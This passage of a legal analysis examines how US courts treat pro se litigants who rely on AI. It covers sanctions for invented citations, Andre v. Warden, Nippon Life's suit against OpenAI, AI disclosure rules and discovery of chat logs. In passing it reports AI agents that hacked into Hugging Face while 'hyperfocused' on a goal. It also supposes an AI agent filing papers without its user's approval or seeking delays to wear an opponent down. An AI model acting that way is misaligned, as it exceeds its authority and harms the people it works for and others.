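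Judging Lena only by what she knows also has a drawback. Her agent can track every deadline, so the landlord would have reason to object if the court excused a late filing because she was a beginner. The approach in *Tracy*, which takes one requirement at a time, suggests a way to handle this. Some judges already use what Shuster calls a "sliding scale" for people with partial experience. A judge could expect Lena to meet the deadlines and formal rules that her agent handles, but still explain the procedure to her at the hearing, where she is on her own. This would adapt *Tracy* rather than apply it, because Lena herself doesn't know the rules that the agent follows.

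### What a judge could do differently

A judge could take that approach only if she knew how Lena had prepared her case. She would not learn this from a bare statement that an AI helped, and such a statement would be a poor reason to read the answer less generously. Litigants who expected the court to be less patient with them after disclosure would also have a reason not to mention the help.

It would help the judge more to know what Lena understands and which parts of the case she controls. The judge could then ask her to describe the heating failure in her own words, much as the Arizona judge wanted the plaintiff's own draft. Before a settlement discussion, the judge could check that Lena knows about the counterclaim and what losing would mean. Lena would get more help from the court because of the disclosure, the opposite of what the leniency argument predicts.

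The old argument still applies more strongly to human ghostwriters than to AI. A lawyer's hidden work can still benefit from leniency meant for people without lawyers, and *Spira* gives judges a remedy if they find out. A direct question about lawyers, like the certificate in the federal court in eastern Virginia, helps judges use that remedy more than a question about AI does, because someone whose lawyer wrote every word can truthfully answer that she used no AI.

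## Who answers for a filing that an AI decided on

A lawyer who secretly writes a litigant's brief avoids the promises that Rule 11 attaches to a signature. Chief Judge Aldrich feared this in *Ellis*, and Judge Kane objected to it in *Johnson*. If the brief is baseless, the court has no lawyer to sanction and is left with a litigant who trusted hers. Requiring the lawyer to sign fixes this by making a second person, who is trained and licensed, answerable for the brief.

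The responsibility argument in its original form does not apply to AI, because an AI has no duty to the court that it could avoid if its role went undisclosed. It can't sign on its own account, pay a fine or lose a license. If Lena, the tenant facing eviction, named her chatbot on the first page of her answer, the judge would still have no one else to sanction.

One could conclude that the human signer answers for everything, so disclosure adds nothing. OpenAI takes roughly this view of Graciela Dela Torre, whose ChatGPT-drafted motions led Nippon Life to sue the company. OpenAI told the court that she was entitled to use ChatGPT and that whether her arguments were appropriate "is a question of her actions," according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. One could also conclude the opposite, that signers certify nothing if they don't understand what they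 sign, because Rule 11 concerns what a person believes after a reasonable inquiry. Someone who only relays an AI's instructions may have made no inquiry and hold no belief about the filing.

A signature on a filing makes the signer liable for it and is also evidence that someone checked it. A person who signs a filing that an AI decided on is as liable as any other signer. She can't escape a fine by proving that she never read the filing, because failing to read it is the violation. But her signature is almost worthless as evidence of checking, and a judge who doesn't know that she is relaying an AI's decisions will give it too much weight.

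### The care courts expect from people without lawyers

Courts have so far held pro se litigants liable for what an AI writes for them, though often with light penalties. In *Jones*, a January 2026 Seventh Circuit decision, Judge Scudder warned that the court would not accept misrepresentations that a pro se litigant "reasonably knows or should know exist." Under "should know," a litigant can fall short through carelessness, without lying. Jones escaped a sanction partly because the court had never before given pro se litigants guidance on AI, an excuse that later litigants in that circuit won't have.

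The standard is still vague, because what people should know depends on what they can check. Most litigants can search online to find out whether a case exists, but far fewer can tell whether a real case supports the AI's argument.

Nine days after *Jones*, the Indiana Court of Appeals was stricter. Steve and Melissa Wilcox, who were suing a contractor, had cited 14 invented cases. The judges accepted that people without lawyers usually lack the paid databases that lawyers use to check citations, but held them "to the same standards as licensed attorneys," according to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*. The court did not fine the couple but treated their arguments as waived, so they lost the appeal, which may have been worse for them than a fine.

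In May 2026 a New York appeals court fined a father $250 for invented authority in a brief he had drafted with AI. New York Appellate Digest's *Father, Pro Se, Drafted His Appellate Brief with GenAI* (2026) explains that the "frivolous conduct" was his failure to verify the citations. The state rule on such conduct covers "any party or attorney," so the court did not need a separate standard for people without lawyers. In California, *Sanctions*, a post on a blog about legal fees, describes a March 2026 decision, *Sheerer v. Panas*, that extended the state's case law on AI-invented authorities to pro se litigants but did not sanction anyone. Five months later another California appeals court ordered a married couple to pay their opponents' legal fees for an appeal that relied on invented authorities, as California Courts Newsroom reported in *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake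 AI-Generated Citations* (2026). The couple had admitted the errors and apologized, but *Appeal Sanctions*, another post on the legal fees blog, notes that they contradicted themselves and lost credibility.

Penalties vary a good deal. A federal judge fined Michael Jarrus and his mother $300 each for three misrepresented citations and warned that failure to pay could end their case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) counted at least 13 New York cases in a year in which judges dealt with invented citations or other false information. Six involved pro se litigants, and the judges were not imposing big fines on them. *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (Mealey's, 2026) describes three state appeals courts that responded to similar errors with a dismissal, an award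 of thousands of dollars in fees, and a warning.

Judges are less patient with litigants who repeatedly file AI fabrications. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a federal court that found at least 17 in one of a plaintiff's briefs and did not sanction him, but did so when a later motion contained 13 more. Law360's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Ohio dismissed a claimant's case, restricted his future filings and imposed a $1,500 penalty, partly because of invented citations and partly because he had repeatedly failed to appear.

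A court can sanction a litigant for false citations without establishing that he used AI. A Michigan federal court fined a man named Kimmel $2,900 because his citations were false, though he never admitted using AI and blamed editing errors and secondhand summaries of cases (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Holding the signer responsible for everything works well for this kind of fault, and a disclosure would have changed little.

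But all of these litigants got into trouble over false content. None of the courts sanctioned a person for letting an AI decide what to file. Invented citations have been the easiest sign that a signer checked nothing. As AI models invent fewer citations, courts will lose that sign, even though people who relay an AI's instructions will understand their filings no better than before.

### *Andre v. Warden*

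Judge Vernon Oliver became suspicious of a prisoner's polished filings and pasted signature, which led him to issue a ruling that covers more than citations. The prisoner, Jesse Andre, had claimed that federal officials denied him up to a year in a halfway house only because they thought he could be deported. The court rejected the claim and refused to alter its judgment. In June 2025, the court received another motion under his name, asking for relief from that judgment.

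On July 31 the judge ordered Andre to state, under penalty of perjury, whether he had personally drafted the motion. If he had not, he had to name the person who had and say whether that person was a lawyer licensed in the district, but none of these questions mentioned AI.

Andre answered on August 11 that he had received only "clerical assistance from a typing service" and that the legal arguments were all his own. The government then produced messages from his prison e-mail account, which Judge Oliver describes in *Andre v. Warden, FCI Danbury*. Six days before Andre filed his answer, someone using the name Alan Adamz at a business called Nuline Legal had e-mailed him the text of that answer, including the denial of legal help, with the subject line "Your draft as requested." The judge also found archived copies of Nuline's website, which advertised paralegal services and had gone offline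 within weeks of his order.

In September Andre repeated his account and complained that the order was "designed to delay resolution." At a hearing in October he abandoned much of that account. He said several friends had helped him, but he refused to name them. He called them jailhouse lawyers, although they were not in custody. He admitted "heavy" reliance on AI and said he had told his friends to ask it certain questions and have it "draft up motions." He said they had also filed some papers for him so he wouldn't miss deadlines.

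The judge then checked the motion's citations and found that one case, *Harriot v. Jamison*, did not exist. The motion also contained two invented quotations and misused more than a dozen cases and rules. It cited one Supreme Court decision as favoring prisoners who amend their claims late, although the Court had ruled against the prisoner on that point. The envelope was suspicious too. Its return address was Andre's Texas prison, but it was postmarked in Jacksonville, Florida, the state where the friend who ran Nuline lived.

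On November 25, 2025, Judge Oliver admonished Andre but did not fine him. The judge also struck the motion with prejudice, so Andre could not refile it. Most of the ruling's findings concern the hidden people and the false answers rather than AI.

| Finding | Basis | Would it apply to someone who used only an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Andre did not personally sign | A helper added an image of his signature and mailed the motion | Not if she signs the paper herself |
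| Nobody made a reasonable inquiry | The motion contained invented and misused authority | Yes, if she files such material unchecked |
| Andre misled the court | He twice described the help as little more than typing | Only if she also gives false answers |
| The court could not tell who was responsible | Andre would not name his friends | Mostly not, since nobody else is behind the paper |

The failure to inquire concerns AI most directly. Judge Oliver used a test from an Oklahoma ruling, *Mattox*, under which a court considers whether a person independently verified every citation. Under that test, a signature "certifies human diligence, not mechanical output." The court also considers whether the signer promptly disclosed the AI and corrected the errors once they were discovered. Disclosure then counts in the signer's favor, but the test does not require anyone to mention AI when filing.

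Another part of *Mattox* concerns whether senior lawyers and the firm supervised the person who made the mistake. Judge Oliver left it out because it doesn't fit pro se litigants. For lawyers, this part lets a court consider the organization that produced the brief as well as the person who signed it. A pro se litigant has no such organization, and the company that provides her software owes the court no duty of supervision.

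The judge doubted that Andre had guided the arguments, because an AI had later produced them. This part of his reasoning goes too far, since a person can decide what to argue and have an AI write it, as Lena does in the drafting version of her case. His better evidence was that Andre's friends had filed some papers without involving him.

The ruling also comes close to the idea that an uninformed signer certifies nothing. Judge Oliver wrote that Andre "could not have personally certified" the motion's arguments, but still found that Andre had violated the certification rule. These findings are compatible if Rule 11 makes a litigant responsible for papers he relies on, even if he never read them, and the judge stressed that Andre had used the filings to advance his case. The judge also found bad faith, which the Second Circuit requires before a court sanctions someone on its own initiative.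 Andre's misleading answers made bad faith much easier to find than it would be in the case of a tenant who had trusted her chatbot and answered honestly.

The old responsibility argument applies fully to the people behind Nuline. Judge Oliver complained that he could not sanction "the responsible individual" without knowing who it was. That individual exists, and Andre would have identified them by answering truthfully. If Andre had used an AI alone, a truthful answer would have given the judge only a product's name.

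### Nippon Life's case against the developer

In *The practice nobody licensed*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeals court, sees a "vacancy" in the law where a responsible party should be. An AI product has a company behind it, and Nippon Life's lawsuit tries to hold OpenAI responsible.

In February 2025 a judge refused to reopen Dela Torre's case so that she could undo her settlement, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason." She had already started another lawsuit, at first against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon. According to Nippon Life's complaint, she then filed 44 motions and similar papers in that lawsuit with ChatGPT's help, plus 14 requests that the court accept certain facts without proof. One request cited a supposed 2013 federal ruling on arbitration, *Carr v. Gateway*, but the citation leads to unrelated cases. When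 Nippon asked ChatGPT about the ruling, the chatbot replied that it knew the case and gave the same citation.

Nippon's complaint against OpenAI, filed in a federal court in Illinois, rests on three theories:

- Interference with a contract: OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knowingly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- Abuse of process: Dela Torre used court procedures to take revenge on Nippon, and ChatGPT helped her do it.
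- Unlicensed practice of law: ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted her court papers without a license.

The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants orders that would stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters and from practicing law in Illinois.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge had not ruled on that request when Kalish described the dispute in October 2026, so no court had yet accepted or rejected any of the theories against OpenAI.

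Much of the argument is about knowledge and intent, because a company interferes with a contract only if it knows of the contract and means to cause the breach. Nippon points out that Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT cannot have the required knowledge or intent, because it generates text by predicting likely words. Kalish reports that Nippon then argued that OpenAI itself intended the result through the way it trained ChatGPT, and knew of the conversations because it monitors them.

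This is the weakest part of Nippon's case. Software that scans conversations for misuse does not give anyone at OpenAI knowledge of one woman's settlement with her insurer. Nippon also cites OpenAI's own report on AI agents that hacked into another company, Hugging Face, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The report undercuts OpenAI's claim that its models merely predict words, but it is little evidence of what the company intended for Dela Torre.

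The licensing theory doesn't depend on intent in the same way, but Nippon chose an awkward statute for it. Illinois has one law against unlicensed practice by individuals and another, from 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services. Nippon relied on the first, though Kalish considers the second the obvious fit. If OpenAI wins because it isn't the kind of "person" the first law covers, the question of corporate liability will remain undecided.

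Some commentators prefer to treat the matter as a question of product design. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that OpenAI's fault was to build a system that did not stop at the line between legal information and legal advice. A follow-up, *Architectural Negligence*, compares the case to two verdicts against Meta in March 2026. One ordered $375 million in civil penalties over child safety on Meta's platforms, and the other found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. The comparison is helpful on design but overlooks that those verdicts concerned harm to the platforms' users, while Nippon's complaint concerns harm that a ChatGPT user did to someone else. The complaint contains no separate product liability claim, although Nippon invoked the doctrine in a later brief.

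### Whether provider liability would fill the gap

If Nippon wins, people who have to respond to AI-written motions would be able to sue a defendant who can pay. Rule 11 sanctions against a pro se litigant are often small, and the litigant may have no money. Nippon puts its losses at about $300,000, and Dela Torre described herself in her filings as impoverished.

But the theories fit Nippon's unusual facts better than they would fit most disputes. Interference requires a contract for the litigant to break. Abuse of process requires an ulterior motive, and Nippon alleges that Dela Torre's was anger. If an AI agent filed motion after motion for a user who only wanted to win, the opponent would find it hard to prove either claim.

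That leaves unlicensed practice, which is too broad because it would cover good legal help as well as bad. An order against OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from correctly telling a tenant like Lena that she may owe less rent for an apartment without heat. A damages award years later also doesn't help the judge in the original case, who has to decide what to do about a motion now.

Disclosure would still be necessary if AI providers were liable, because an opponent has to know which company to sue. Nippon matched the layout of Dela Torre's filings to ChatGPT's output, down to a scales-of-justice symbol in the headings. It could also point to a filing in which she defended ChatGPT as a tool for people like her. A more careful litigant would leave neither clue. If courts held providers liable, naming the AI to the other side would be much more useful than it is today, but it would not give the opponent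 a provider to sue if the litigant ran a freely available model on her own computer.

### If Lena relays everything

Suppose Lena's agent files the counterclaim, she taps "approve" without reading it, and the landlord asks the judge for sanctions. If her state follows the federal rule, which allows a judge to sanction a lawyer, a law firm or a party, the judge could sanction Lena as a party, but the rule doesn't cover her agent or the company that runs it. The judge could try to reach the company through the law on unlicensed practice, but that would raise all the questions still open in Nippon's case.

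Lena could hardly argue that she never signed, as someone in Andre's position might. In federal court, a filing counts as signed if a person authorized it and it was sent through her own electronic account with her name in the signature block. Tapping "approve" probably counts as authorization. If the agent had filed without asking her, the counterclaim would have no valid signature, and the judge could strike it.

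Lena's risk of punishment depends on what is wrong with the counterclaim. If it cites invented cases, she is in the same position as the New York father, and the first time she would probably get a warning or a small fine. A false statement about the apartment would be harder to excuse. Lena knows the heating was off for seven weeks, so if the agent wrote 12, she could have caught the mistake by reading the page, without any legal training.

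If the counterclaim is accurate and legally sound, Lena has still certified an inquiry that she never made, but the landlord would have trouble pointing to any harm from it. No court in the pro se cases above sanctioned someone over a paper that turned out to be correct.

The hardest case is a lawful step that the agent takes for a bad reason, such as requesting a later hearing date only to wear the landlord down. Lena's own motives are innocent, and the judge can't sanction the agent, even if an AI agent can have an aim. The judge might infer a bad purpose from the effect of the filings, or decide that Lena is answerable for whatever she let the agent do. Neither *Jones* nor *Andre* settles this. The practical response is to order Lena not to seek further delays without permission. If the agent then requests a delay without it, she has disobeyed the order, and the judge need not work out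 whose purpose the request served.

A false answer to the judge's questions would make things worse for Lena, as one did for Andre. Even if the agent drafted that answer too, as Nuline drafted Andre's, Lena would be the one misleading the court.

Telling the judge about the agent at the start would not reduce Lena's liability for anything it files, but it would give the judge a reason to ask Lena, before ruling on the counterclaim, whether she wants to go ahead with it. If she said yes, the landlord would be facing a counterclaim that a person had decided to pursue. Otherwise, she could withdraw it before he had to pay anyone to answer it.

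## What courts now require people to say about AI in their filings

Whether Lena has to tell a judge about her AI agent depends on the court, and sometimes on the judge. American courts have no common rule on AI in written argument. A few ban it, some require filers to disclose it, and others require only that filers confirm they have checked the filing. The rest rely on their existing rules.

*Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray, roughly shows how common each approach is. On June 22, 2026, it listed 5 entries that prohibit AI, 145 that require disclosure, verification or both, and 357 that suggest caution. It doesn't count disclosure separately, and it mixes general rules with rulings in single cases. Some of the 145 may be local Florida orders that had lost their force a week earlier.

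### Bans on AI

Judge Christopher Boyko, of the federal trial court in northern Ohio, has the simplest rule. The *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* (Boyko) bars lawyers and pro se litigants from using AI "in the preparation of any filing." A violation can lead to a fine, a contempt finding or dismissal of the case. If Lena's dispute were in his court, she would break the rule by handing the whole case to an agent or even by asking a chatbot to fix her grammar.

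The ban exempts information from legal databases such as Westlaw and from search engines such as Google and Bing. Both search engines now show AI-written answers with their results, which makes the exemption harder to apply. The order also requires anyone in a case to tell the judge immediately if they discover AI in any document filed in it, including an opponent's.

An order from the federal court for western North Carolina requires lawyers to certify with every brief that they did not use AI, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

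New York's court system considered and rejected a ban on AI use. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) points out that software companies keep adding AI to everyday programs, so people may be "excusably unaware" that they are using it. The committee also thought a ban would rule out many good uses.

### A statement in every filing

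Judge Nina Wang, of the federal trial court in Colorado, permits filers to use generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text. Her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), which took effect on December 1, 2025, requires every filing to certify whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. If so, the signers must also certify that a person has checked the AI's language for accuracy and that every citation refers to real authority. The judge may strike a filing without the certificate, but the filer can then correct it and file again.

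The AI order requires everyone who helped draft the filing to sign the certificate. As a side effect, a lawyer who secretly wrote part of a pro se brief would have to sign too. Judge Kane, of the same court, wanted such lawyers to sign in 1994, but in *Johnson* he could only publish a warning to them.

Since February 2024, Judge S. Kato Crews of the same court has also required a certificate stating whether AI was used, according to *Judicial Orders*, a list kept by EDRM, an organization for specialists in electronic evidence.

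Some Colorado state judges ask for much more detail. In *Rule 11 Is enough*, Baskerville quotes an order that requires a notice on the first page and a list of the AI-generated passages by page and by paragraph or line. Baskerville, a trial lawyer, objects that he often has AI write a first draft, then cuts, rewrites, reorganizes and adds his own research until he can't tell which lines are the AI's. That is a convincing objection to line-by-line labeling but a weak one to Judge Wang's order, since he could easily say that he had used AI.

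### Florida's local orders and the rule that replaced them

In January 2026 the courts in Miami-Dade and Broward counties began to require disclosure from both lawyers and pro se litigants. In Miami-Dade, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* required anyone who used generative AI to prepare a court paper to disclose this "on the face of the filing." Filers also had to certify that they had independently verified the facts and citations and accepted full responsibility for them. An updated version warned pro se litigants that they must be ready to accept the consequences of procedural mistakes, invented authorities and "any nondisclosure."

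Broward also required filers to name the AI tool. *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence* (Marbut, 2026) quotes both orders and lists the penalties, which ranged from striking the filing to contempt.

The Miami-Dade and Broward requirements each lasted less than six months. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected to the patchwork of rules they had created. Since June 15, Florida's courts may not require people to disclose AI use or make AI-related certifications, whether by local order, a judge's own practices or "other means." They may still warn and teach people about AI. Within days, Judge Melanie Chase withdrew the AI order of the circuit that includes Seminole County in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (Chase, 2026). The Miami-Dade and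 Broward requirements ended on June 15 whether or not those circuits withdrew them.

In their place, the Florida justices expanded the statewide rule on signatures. Anyone who signed a filing already represented that she had read it, that there were good grounds for it, and that she was not filing it to cause delay. A signer now also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." The rule also applies to people who represent themselves, and it does not mention AI. A judge can impose sanctions for a violation after giving the signer a chance to respond.

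### Checking without disclosure in New York and Connecticut

New York reached a similar result with a milder approach. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added a new Part 161 to the court rules, effective June 1, 2026. It declares a policy that courts should not prohibit the use of AI to prepare papers or require lawyers and parties to disclose it "upon submitting papers." Judges may adopt their own rules, and the order encourages them to use the attached model rule. Under the model rule, a person who used AI must carefully review the paper, and her signature certifies that she did so and that the paper contains nothing invented.

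Florida forbids local disclosure requirements, while New York only discourages them. A notice the state bar published, *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (New York Unified Court System, 2026), confirms that individual judges can still set their own AI rules. Some had done so before Part 161, so litigants in New York should check their judge's requirements.

In June 2026, Connecticut's judges adopted a rule for anyone who uses generative AI in "the creation or editing" of a court document. The filer must independently verify all the citations, legal authorities and evidence the AI produced, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Signing the document certifies compliance, and a person who fails to verify can lose the case by default. The court and its clerks have no duty to check. The rule defines generative AI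 partly by a list of products, including Google Bard, which was renamed Gemini in 2024. The state's two higher courts published their own AI rules soon after, as Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors* reports.

### Judges who see no need for a new rule

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, who sits in the same Colorado court as Judge Wang, has chosen not to issue an order on AI. In *Between hype and fear* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), she explains that she can't tell whether a filing is accurate from knowing that a lawyer used AI, and that Rule 11 already lets her deal with inaccurate filings. She worries that a certificate makes a filing look more careful than it is. She expects differing orders to burden small law firms and pro se litigants most, and thinks they may discourage them from using AI. Instead of an order, she publishes guidance asking people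 to check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they submit.

Another magistrate judge, Gabriel Fuentes of Illinois, tried an AI order for almost a year and then withdrew it. Law360 reports that he had come to find it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

### The reasons on each side

New York's committee gave the fullest argument against disclosure. It concluded that "no useful purpose is served by requiring such disclosure," and it reasoned as follows:

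1. Everyone who signs a paper must already make sure that it is accurate.
2. If she has not done so and the paper contains something false, the court can punish her whether or not she used AI.
3. If she has done so, her use of AI is irrelevant.
4. A judge might want to read AI-assisted papers with more suspicion, but a paper that its signer has properly checked does not deserve it.

The Miami-Dade order stated that transparency about AI "promotes accountability, fairness, and public confidence in the judicial process." Judge Wang's order and Judge Boyko's ban give no policy reasons.

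If a court cares only about accuracy, New York's approach is better. The Miami-Dade certificate made filers more accountable mainly by making them promise to check, and a court can require that promise without asking about AI.

The committee's argument is weaker for people without lawyers, because it depends on them being able to check their filings and on courts punishing them if they don't. In the same report, the Advisory Committee acknowledges that unrepresented litigants may not know all the rules that lawyers follow, and that courts give most of them only a warning when their briefs contain material that an AI made up.

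The third step also treats AI only as a drafting tool. If Lena's agent chose her counterclaim, she could verify every citation and the judge would still be wrong about who chose it. Dominguez Braswell comes closer to this problem than the committee does. She lists over-reliance on AI among the "quieter" risks that worry her more than invented cases, but she doubts that disclosure would help.

### The older split over ghostwriting

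The courts that object to undisclosed help from lawyers are only partly the same courts that object to undisclosed help from AI.

| Courts | A lawyer's hidden drafting | Drafting by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trial court in Colorado | Judge Kane condemned it in *Johnson* | Wang requires a statement in every filing; Dominguez Braswell requires none |
| Florida state courts | The paper must state that a lawyer helped | Local courts may not require disclosure |
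| Courts in New York | The federal appeals court excused it for simple petitions in *Liu* | State policy opposes required disclosure |
| Federal trial courts in Georgia | Several rulings condemn it | The Middle District warns pro se parties about AI but does not ask them to report it |

New York is fairly consistent, although its row in the table combines a federal ruling with a state policy. Florida and Georgia are strict about lawyers but lenient about AI. Judges in Colorado's federal court disagree with one another.

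Florida's position is easier to defend than it may seem. The complaints about lawyers evading duties and filers getting unearned leniency don't apply well to chatbots. Courts wrote their AI rules mostly in response to invented citations, which the person signing a filing can catch by checking them.

The arguments from the debate over ghostwritten filings have carried over to AI better than the sides have. New York's committee calls AI use irrelevant in a properly checked paper, which is close to the American Bar Association's 2007 claim that a ghostwriter's help is immaterial. Baskerville asks how an AI's first draft differs from one by a junior lawyer at his firm, since no court makes the signing lawyer say which sentences a colleague wrote. The comparison works for a lawyer like Baskerville, who edits the draft and vouches for it, but less well for a pro se litigant, who often can't vouch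 for the law.

### Constitutional objections to compelled disclosure

Judge Wang's order has survived at least one challenge. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff asked her to withdraw the reference to it in his case. He argued that the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on his work product, and amounted to legislating from the bench. On April 17, 2026, she rejected all these arguments as "without merit." The passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* gives no reasons. She was also ruling on her own order, so the decision offers other judges little to rely on.

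According to the blog, the First Amendment generally doesn't prevent courts from requiring or forbidding statements in briefs. Courts constantly require word counts, tables of contents, proof that the other side received a copy, and disclosures of who paid for an outside group's brief. They also forbid much that people could say elsewhere, such as insults to the judge. An order to include the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief might be different because it would compel a viewpoint, but a statement about AI use doesn't express one.

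The due process and equal protection arguments look weak too. The order applies to every filing, whoever submits it, and a person who forgets the certificate gets another chance. The objection that the judge is legislating from the bench also looks weak, because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a judge regulate practice in her own court within federal law and local rules. But the rules bar her from punishing someone for breaking a requirement found only in such an order if that person had no actual notice of it. This matters to pro se litigants, who may not think to look for a judge's standing orders.

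The work-product objection is harder to dismiss. Work product is material prepared for litigation, which the other side usually cannot demand to see. Baskerville argues that marking AI passages line by line could reveal which parts of a brief came from a client's confidential material, and through that some of the lawyer's strategy. A yes-or-no certificate reveals far less. Since February 2026, several courts have had to decide how much of a person's dealings with an AI the other side can obtain.

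### Whether the other side can read the chats

A chat log can reveal more than a disclosure statement. Lawyers defending employers have begun to demand the AI prompts of workers who represent themselves, and a lawyer for workers told Bloomberg Government that a plaintiff's first account to a chatbot could hurt her if it differs from her court papers. The log might also show whether the worker or the chatbot was making the decisions.

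The first two rulings came a week apart and reached opposite results. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan on February 10, Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. She replied that ChatGPT was a drafting tool and that her opponents "cannot discover what I think," according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. The court agreed that her chats were work product. Typing into ChatGPT had not waived that protection, because a person loses it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. The court called AI programs "tools, not persons," as quoted in Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*.

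In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled on February 17 that attorney-client privilege and work-product protection did not cover a securities fraud defendant's chats with Anthropic's Claude. The defendant had lawyers but had discussed his defenses with Claude on his own initiative. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential talks with a lawyer, but Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic told users in its terms that it collects what they type and what Claude answers. The chats were not work product because he had not written them "at the behest of counsel" and they did not show his lawyers' strategy, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI Privilege Case Tracker*.

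Later rulings have mostly followed *Warner*. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), Archie Morgan was suing his former employer without a lawyer. On March 30, the Colorado magistrate judge who had declined to write an AI order ruled that his AI work was protected. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, while the federal civil rule protects material prepared by "a party" and not only by lawyers. She also reasoned that Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a pro se litigant is both party and advocate.

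She sees no use in a routine statement about AI in every brief, but she will order disclosure when the other side can say what it needs to know and why. She made Morgan name the AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information, because the company needed the name to find out where its information had gone and he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy. She also barred both sides from entering such information into mainstream chatbots.

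Two state rulings followed in June. In *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), the plaintiffs subpoenaed the AI provider for all the prompts, uploads and answers behind the filings of John Recchio, a pro se defendant. Recchio compared his use of AI to making notes on a legal pad. The judge cancelled the subpoena (National Law Review, *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs*, 2026), but also reminded Recchio of Part 161 and warned that AI use "cannot go unfettered" (Gregg and Clinton, *AI Discovery After Heppner*, 2026).

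A day earlier, a Texas judge had gone further in *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital* and protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman who had lawyers. But the judge ordered his side to disclose which case documents had gone into ChatGPT, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026).

Expert witnesses get less protection, because the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts an expert's team used to select documents for her. The district judge ruled that those prompts are part of the basis for her opinions.

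All of these are trial-court rulings, and the protection has limits. Spencer Fane notes that an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law cites older Alabama and California decisions that denied pro se litigants work-product protection for their own notes.

Disclosure rules so far generally let a court that has a reason to ask find out that someone used AI, and usually which tool, but mostly not what the person typed or what the AI answered.

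It is less clear how this would apply to someone who lets an AI decide. The Michigan court treated Warner's use of ChatGPT as a way of working out her own thoughts, while the New York court treated Claude as a third party Heppner had talked to. If an AI agent picked Lena's counterclaim, the log would contain little of her thinking to protect. The log might still be protected, because the federal rule also covers material prepared "for" a party. If so, the landlord could not obtain the best evidence of who made the decision and would have to rely on Lena's answer to the judge.

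### No rule asks who made the decision

The AI rules differ in what they demand, but all of them concern the paper and how the filer produced it.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the filer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Boyko | AI in preparing any filing | Avoid it, and report any AI use discovered in the case |
| Wang | Every filing | State whether anyone used generative AI, and certify the checking if so |
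| Miami-Dade (until June 2026) | Generative AI in preparing a court paper | Disclose it and certify the checking |
| Broward (until June 2026) | AI in preparing, researching, drafting or filing | Name the tool and certify the checking |
| New York's model rule | AI in preparing a paper | Review the paper; the signature certifies this |
| Supreme Court of Florida | Every filing | Read it and cite real authorities accurately; the signature represents this |
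| Connecticut | Generative AI in creating or editing a document | Verify what the AI produced; the signature certifies this |

None of these texts requires filers to say whether the AI chose what to file. The broader catalogs have no category for decisions made by AI either. EDRM sorts judges' orders by whether they deal with disclosure, confidentiality, prohibitions, certification, accuracy, bias or having a lawyer, and the Ropes & Gray tracker has filters for AI used in drafting and in research. Judges issue orders one at a time, so one that requires this disclosure could still exist.

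Two court orders come close to requiring people to disclose that they are relaying an AI's instructions. Broward's order covered AI used in "filing documents," which would have included an agent that submits papers through Lena's account, but she would only have had to name the agent and vouch for the contents. New York's order uses a federal statute's wording to define AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions," but the rest of the order deals only with preparing papers.

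Lena would violate most of the rules if she tapped "approve" without reading the counterclaim. Florida's rule is the clearest, because her signature there represents that she has read the document. Judge Wang's is looser because it lets "the filer or another human" review the AI's language, so Lena could leave the review to her sister. If Lena reads the counterclaim, checks the citations and makes any required disclosures, she satisfies every rule in the table except Judge Boyko's ban, even if she files it only because the agent told her to.

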